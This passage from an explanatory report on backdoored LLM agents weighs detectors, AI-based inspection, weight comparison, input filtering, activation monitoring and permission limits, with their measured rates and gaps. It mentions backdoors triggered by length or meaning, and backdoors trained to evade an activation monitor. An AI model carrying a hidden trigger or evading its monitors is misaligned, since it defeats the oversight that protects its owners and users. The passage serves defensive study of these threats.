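However, the test was easy. All the edited models are variants of three base models, and variants of the same base could appear in both the training and test sets. Three of the checks come directly from the mathematics of the attack. Zeng and colleagues accept that the detector needs testing on other kinds of edit, and an attacker who knows the checks could try to avoid them. The false alarm rate would also be a problem for a public collection of models. If one model in 1,000 carried such an edit, only about one alarm in a hundred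 would be correct.

Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI systems to inspect each model without telling them what to look for. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, flagged 72.8% of the 114 edited models and one of the 103 clean ones, but gave no decision on nearly all the rest. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, flagged 56.1% of the edited models and two clean ones, and called 41.2% of the edited models clean. If a model were flagged whenever either system flagged it, at most 2.9% of clean models would be flagged. At least 72.8% of edited models would be detected, or 88.1% if the two systems missed edited models independently. The published totals don't show how many edited models both systems missed.

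### Advice about layers of protection

Based on Lazarus, Microsoft's researchers recommend comparing a model's weights with those of the original it is supposedly based on. This kind of edit changes a few weights by a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little. One of the researchers told Help Net Security, for *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. The detection rates above do not measure how well the comparison works, because those detectors had no original to compare with.

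They also advise owners to give an agent only the permissions it needs, run its code in isolation, restrict its network access and require a person to approve important actions. These limits leave the backdoor in place but can contain the damage, and they don't depend on recognising the trigger.

Reese and colleagues take the same approach when they advise combining provenance checks, run-time filtering and monitoring. The table shows what each layer might contribute. The middle columns are inferred from how the attacks work, and the last column gives the relevant measurements.

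| Layer | Could stop | Could miss | Measured evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights with a trusted original | Edits made after the original's release | Backdoors already in the original | None for the comparison itself |
| Filtering inputs | Triggers made of odd words | Triggers based on length or meaning | ONION left at least 90.5% attack success against MetaBackdoor |
| Monitoring the model's internal activity | Backdoors that change this activity in a known way | Backdoors trained to avoid the monitor | AUROC above 99% in controlled tests |
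| Limiting permissions | Harmful actions, whatever the trigger | Insecure code or false statements that a person accepts | None reported with the advice |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the work behind the monitoring figure. Simple classifiers used a backdoored model's activations to detect when it was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. The paper warns that the result may not carry over to other models or to a backdoor trained against the monitor.

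The advice to use several layers is sensible, since they rely on different things and one can fail without affecting the others. But neither Microsoft's researchers nor Reese and colleagues compared using all the layers with using only some of them. The TrojAI ensemble tests did not include provenance checks or permissions.

A direct test would give the same agents several kinds of backdoor, run each layer alone and then all of them together, and record how many legitimate tasks each setup blocked. It would also have to count the harmful actions agents complete, as well as the harmful commands they write, because restricting an agent's permissions can prevent the damage without changing the attack success rate.
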